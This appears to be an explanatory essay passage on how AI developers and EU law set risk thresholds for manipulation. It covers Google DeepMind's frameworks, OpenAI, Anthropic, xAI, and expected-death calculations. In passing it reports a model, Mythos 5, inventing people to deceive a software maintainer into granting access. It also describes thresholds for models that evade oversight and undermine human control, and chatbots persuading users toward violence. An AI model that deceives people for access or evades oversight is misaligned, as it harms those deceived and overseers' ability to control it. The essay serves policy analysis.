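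Making people or models more resistant to persuasion can also prevent beneficial persuasion. In an earlier example, a chatbot talked 25 users into violence each year and 20 out of it, adding five attackers. A safeguard that halved both effects would reduce the addition to 2.5. If the chatbot instead talked 20 users into violence and 25 out of it, it would prevent five attacks a year, and the same safeguard would reduce that number to 2.5. Nobody has measured whether any real chatbot talks more users into violence than out of it. This is a good reason to prefer selective safeguards, such as training a model to question a delusion, over ones that make the model or its users harder to persuade of anything.

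## Setting risk thresholds and priorities

Safeguards cost money and restrict harmless users, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to justify them. Most leading developers use capability thresholds. Nearly all of these developers set one for help with weapons or hacking, and several set one for AI that escapes human control, but they disagree about whether to set one for manipulation.

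### How a capability threshold works

The developer starts from a threat model and works out the minimum ability an AI model would need for the chain to succeed. Suppose saboteurs could get into the water company's network but couldn't write code to override its sensors. A model that could write such code would complete the chain, so that ability is the threshold. The developer tests each new model for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it.

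Models can improve a lot between tests, so the developer also needs a margin. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are "critical capability levels", and each has a lower alert threshold. Google assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. If, for example, the critical level is a score of 80 and models gain at most 10 points between tests, an alert threshold of 70 is low enough. But if progress doubles, a model could go from 69 to 89 between tests without any warning.

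Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if its staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company's own reviewers agree. They can take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since releasing another model with the same capabilities would add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company argues this way, each can use the others' releases to excuse its own.

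A company can also move its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025. Google then revised its method, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the revised method as better calibrated to real-world harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, objects that Google relies on the model's lack of practical laboratory knowledge and has no good plan for noticing when that changes.

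### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Flynn, King and Dragan announced a critical level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not quantify "substantially".

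Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a source of severe harm is at an early stage, and Google may change the level considerably. Results on one subject are a poor guide to others, so a single test can't cover every high-stakes context. King writes that researchers are still working out how to test ethically on deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

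The level covers only misuse. It would apply if extremists used a persuasive chatbot to recruit the water saboteur, but not if the chatbot talked him into the sabotage by accident. For the same reason, Google judges models against it mainly by efficacy and gives propensity less weight.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the level or come near the alert threshold. In a study of 610 people, it changed beliefs and behaviour more on most measures than cards with written arguments did. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. But a study this small would miss a difference of 5 percentage points between the two models more than half the time.

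The next model also stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a largest odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 percent of people who read the cards changed their minds, that ratio would mean that 47 percent of those who talked to the model did. The model card doesn't give the ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes separate threat models and outside testing for manipulation, but it evaluates misuse safeguards only for cyberattacks and weapons.

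Google can test hacking more completely than radicalization, because it can simulate a whole attack but can't run a whole radicalization, even in a laboratory. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, but none of 13 new ones that simulate an attack from start to finish. Google therefore had good grounds for concluding that the model was still below the critical level.

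For direct AI action, Google added a lower "tracked" level in April 2026. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Manipulation has no such level. Thresholds for autonomous action can also be vague, however. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, says the tracked level is arguably the most important one to get right, but that Google doesn't explain how it will test for it.

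Both levels may miss mixed cases. When Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer, nobody was misusing it, so a manipulation level like Google's wouldn't have applied. The other level wouldn't have applied either, because the maintainer wasn't part of the agent's oversight. A company could test a model against both levels and still not learn how well it tricks strangers into giving it access.

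### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. A model would have reached the highest level if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its written rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

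Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Slow changes in public opinion don't fit the immediacy requirement well. OpenAI also stopped tracking model autonomy as its own category, but it still tracks AI self-improvement and made autonomous replication a research category, which it studies without a fixed threshold. Persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category.

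Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk but said the capability was not understood well enough to include. Version 3, from February 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by Anthropic's own models, so it has a threshold for a kind of direct AI action but none for manipulation. According to the GovAI commentary, Anthropic has also promised to publish Risk Reports and, under some conditions, to have outsiders review them.

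Other companies also differ in which risks their policies cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Five list loss of control, misalignment or autonomous operation as a risk, and only Google's and NVIDIA's list manipulation. xAI has since begun to assess harmful manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts alongside weapons and hacking.

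A company's manipulation threshold doesn't ensure that its models will refuse to manipulate people. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being jailbroken. Google was the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold, but its model was the least restrictive. The threshold triggered nothing because Google had judged the model too weak to reach it.

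### What European rules require

In Europe, all three companies have to consider manipulation anyway, because they have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That includes a propaganda campaign or an attempt to sway a head of government, but probably not a chatbot that flatters a single lonely user.

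Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks. Under the code, as METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This applies even to a signatory that thinks dangerous persuasion cannot be measured. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet European and Californian requirements, so their main safety policies do not contain all of their commitments.

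Article 5 of the AI Act works quite differently. It has applied since February 2025 and bans certain practices whatever the model's capabilities. An AI system breaks the ban on manipulation only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
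3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books would probably escape the ban, because choosing a slightly worse book is hardly significant harm. The water case easily meets the harm requirement, since the victims can be other people. But it may not meet the first condition, because a court might not accept that unintended flattery is a "purposefully manipulative" technique, even though the ban also covers systems that distort behaviour without aiming to.

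It's also unclear how to apply "reasonably likely" to rare harms. If a chatbot has 100 million users and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of being talked into an attack, serious harm is extremely unlikely for any one user, but the expected number of attacks across all users is ten. A regulator would probably find no violation if it looked at single conversations, but might well find one if it looked at the whole product.

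### Whether manipulation should have a threshold

The case for a persuasion threshold rests partly on scale. Kowal and colleagues point out that models are cheap as well as persuasive, so terrorists or political groups could use them on hundreds of thousands of people. Chatbots have also persuaded people to sign real petitions and give away money. By contrast, the best laboratory trial of biological uplift found no significant effect, yet developers have thresholds for biology. Harm through people is also very hard to detect once a model is in use, which makes testing before release more important.

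In biology, the point at which a novice can make a dangerous virus is an obvious threshold, because it could clearly lead to mass death. Nobody has found an equivalent for persuasion. It isn't clear that a 10-point effect on a 100-point scale is safe, or that a 20-point effect is catastrophic.

Google recommends the same security against theft for a manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks, and much stricter security for one that could fully automate AI research. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. This is persuasive for propaganda, although slow harm is also easier to overlook. The argument doesn't work for cases that combine human and AI action, because a person may need to consent only for a moment.

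Harm from lawful speech is harder to prevent. Stopping a model from explaining how to make a virus has little effect on most users. The ability to persuade is much harder to remove without losing its benefits, and a government that required developers to remove it would face serious free-speech objections.

OpenAI responds by restricting how the ability is used, without limiting the ability itself. The refusals that Kowal and colleagues measured suggest this can work against people who openly ask for extremist propaganda. But usage rules can't stop someone who has stolen a model or runs a freely available one, and they don't address a chatbot that encourages violence without being asked.

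The importance of this dispute depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A rough threshold that triggers more testing does little damage if it's wrong. But one that requires a company to withhold a model from hundreds of millions of people needs far better evidence than anyone has now.

### Where the line could go

One candidate threshold is persuasion better than that of human experts. AI has already passed it in text conversations with strangers, where it beat champion debaters. No catastrophe followed, and champion debaters don't cause catastrophes, which suggests that the threshold is in the wrong place. The AI's advantage also came from the volume of text it produced, so the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on how quickly the testers let it write.

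OpenAI's old top risk level for persuasion was set too high, because it required a model to be able to persuade almost everyone. A plan that can use anybody's help may need only one person in 1,000 to comply, so a model could be very dangerous long before it reached that level.

Effects on demanding actions would be closer to the harm. Researchers could test increasingly demanding actions, from giving a signature to donating £1, then £100, then a weekend's work, and set the threshold at one of them. Fewer people take each successive action, so the studies have to get bigger. If 1 percent of people would act anyway and a model doubles that share, researchers need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If 0.1 percent would act anyway and the model doubles that, they need about 23,500. Researchers also can't ethically test effects on violence itself,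 so someone would still have to guess how a weekend's work relates to it.

A third possibility is to require effects that last for months, which matter most for radicalization. Current models might not meet this threshold, because most of their measured effect on opinions fades by then. But such a test would finish too late. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, so a six-month follow-up of the older model would have ended well after the newer one came out. How long an effect lasts is also irrelevant in most mixed cases.

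A narrower threshold, for deceiving people who control access to something, would probably be easier to defend. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A developer could similarly hire people to guard a worthless password, warn them that someone will try to get it, and measure how many give it to the model and how many give it to a skilled human fraudster. The resulting success rate would fit directly into a risk model, and few people would object on free-speech grounds. However, the developer would learn almost nothing about radicalization from this test.

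### When one guess decides the ranking

A developer or government with a limited budget also has to decide which scenarios to work on first. The usual method is to multiply each scenario's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. Google used rough estimates of this kind for weapons scenarios, calling them highly uncertain but useful for setting priorities. It declined to estimate the harm from automated AI research because the scenarios were too abstract and had no historical data.

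Here is an invented comparison. A disaster from direct AI action has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would kill a million people:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

A human-mediated disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and would kill 10,000:

1/100 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

Direct AI action looks ten times as bad. Now suppose that there is a further 1 in 500 chance each year that human-mediated harm leads to something much worse, such as a war, and kills a million people. That adds

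1/500 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year,

for a total of 2,100, and human-mediated harm is now more than twice as bad. The number that reversed the ranking is also the one that the analyst knows least about.

| Yearly chance of the million-death mediated disaster | Expected deaths from mediated harm | Worse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Direct |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | Direct |
| 1 in 2,000 | 600 | Direct |
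| About 1 in 1,100 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 500 | 2,100 | Mediated |

Experience won't soon show whether the annual chance of such a disaster is 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of getting through four years without one is 99.2 percent in the first case and 99.96 percent in the second, so four years without a disaster would be almost no evidence for the lower figure.

Averaging expert opinions can hide disagreement from a reader who sees only the final ranking. If half the experts say 1 in 500 and the other half say 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 950. Human-mediated harm then ranks slightly ahead, at 1,150 expected deaths, even though half the experts think direct action is five times as bad.

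A report should give the two parts of the human-mediated estimate separately, with the source of each number. It should also give the break-even point. Human-mediated harm ranks first if the yearly chance of the million-death disaster is above about 1 in 1,100, and nobody has data that could show whether it is. The report should also show how the ranking depends on the figure for direct action. If the yearly chance of direct action were 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would account for 2,500 expected deaths and rank first again.

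Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the unknown number. Suppose that $10 million could either halve the risk from direct action or cut the risk from human-mediated harm by a tenth. Halving the direct risk would prevent 500 expected deaths a year. Cutting the human-mediated risk by a tenth would prevent 210 if the frightening guess is right and 10 if there is no such risk. In both cases, the money should go to reducing the direct risk, even though human-mediated harm might be the larger danger.
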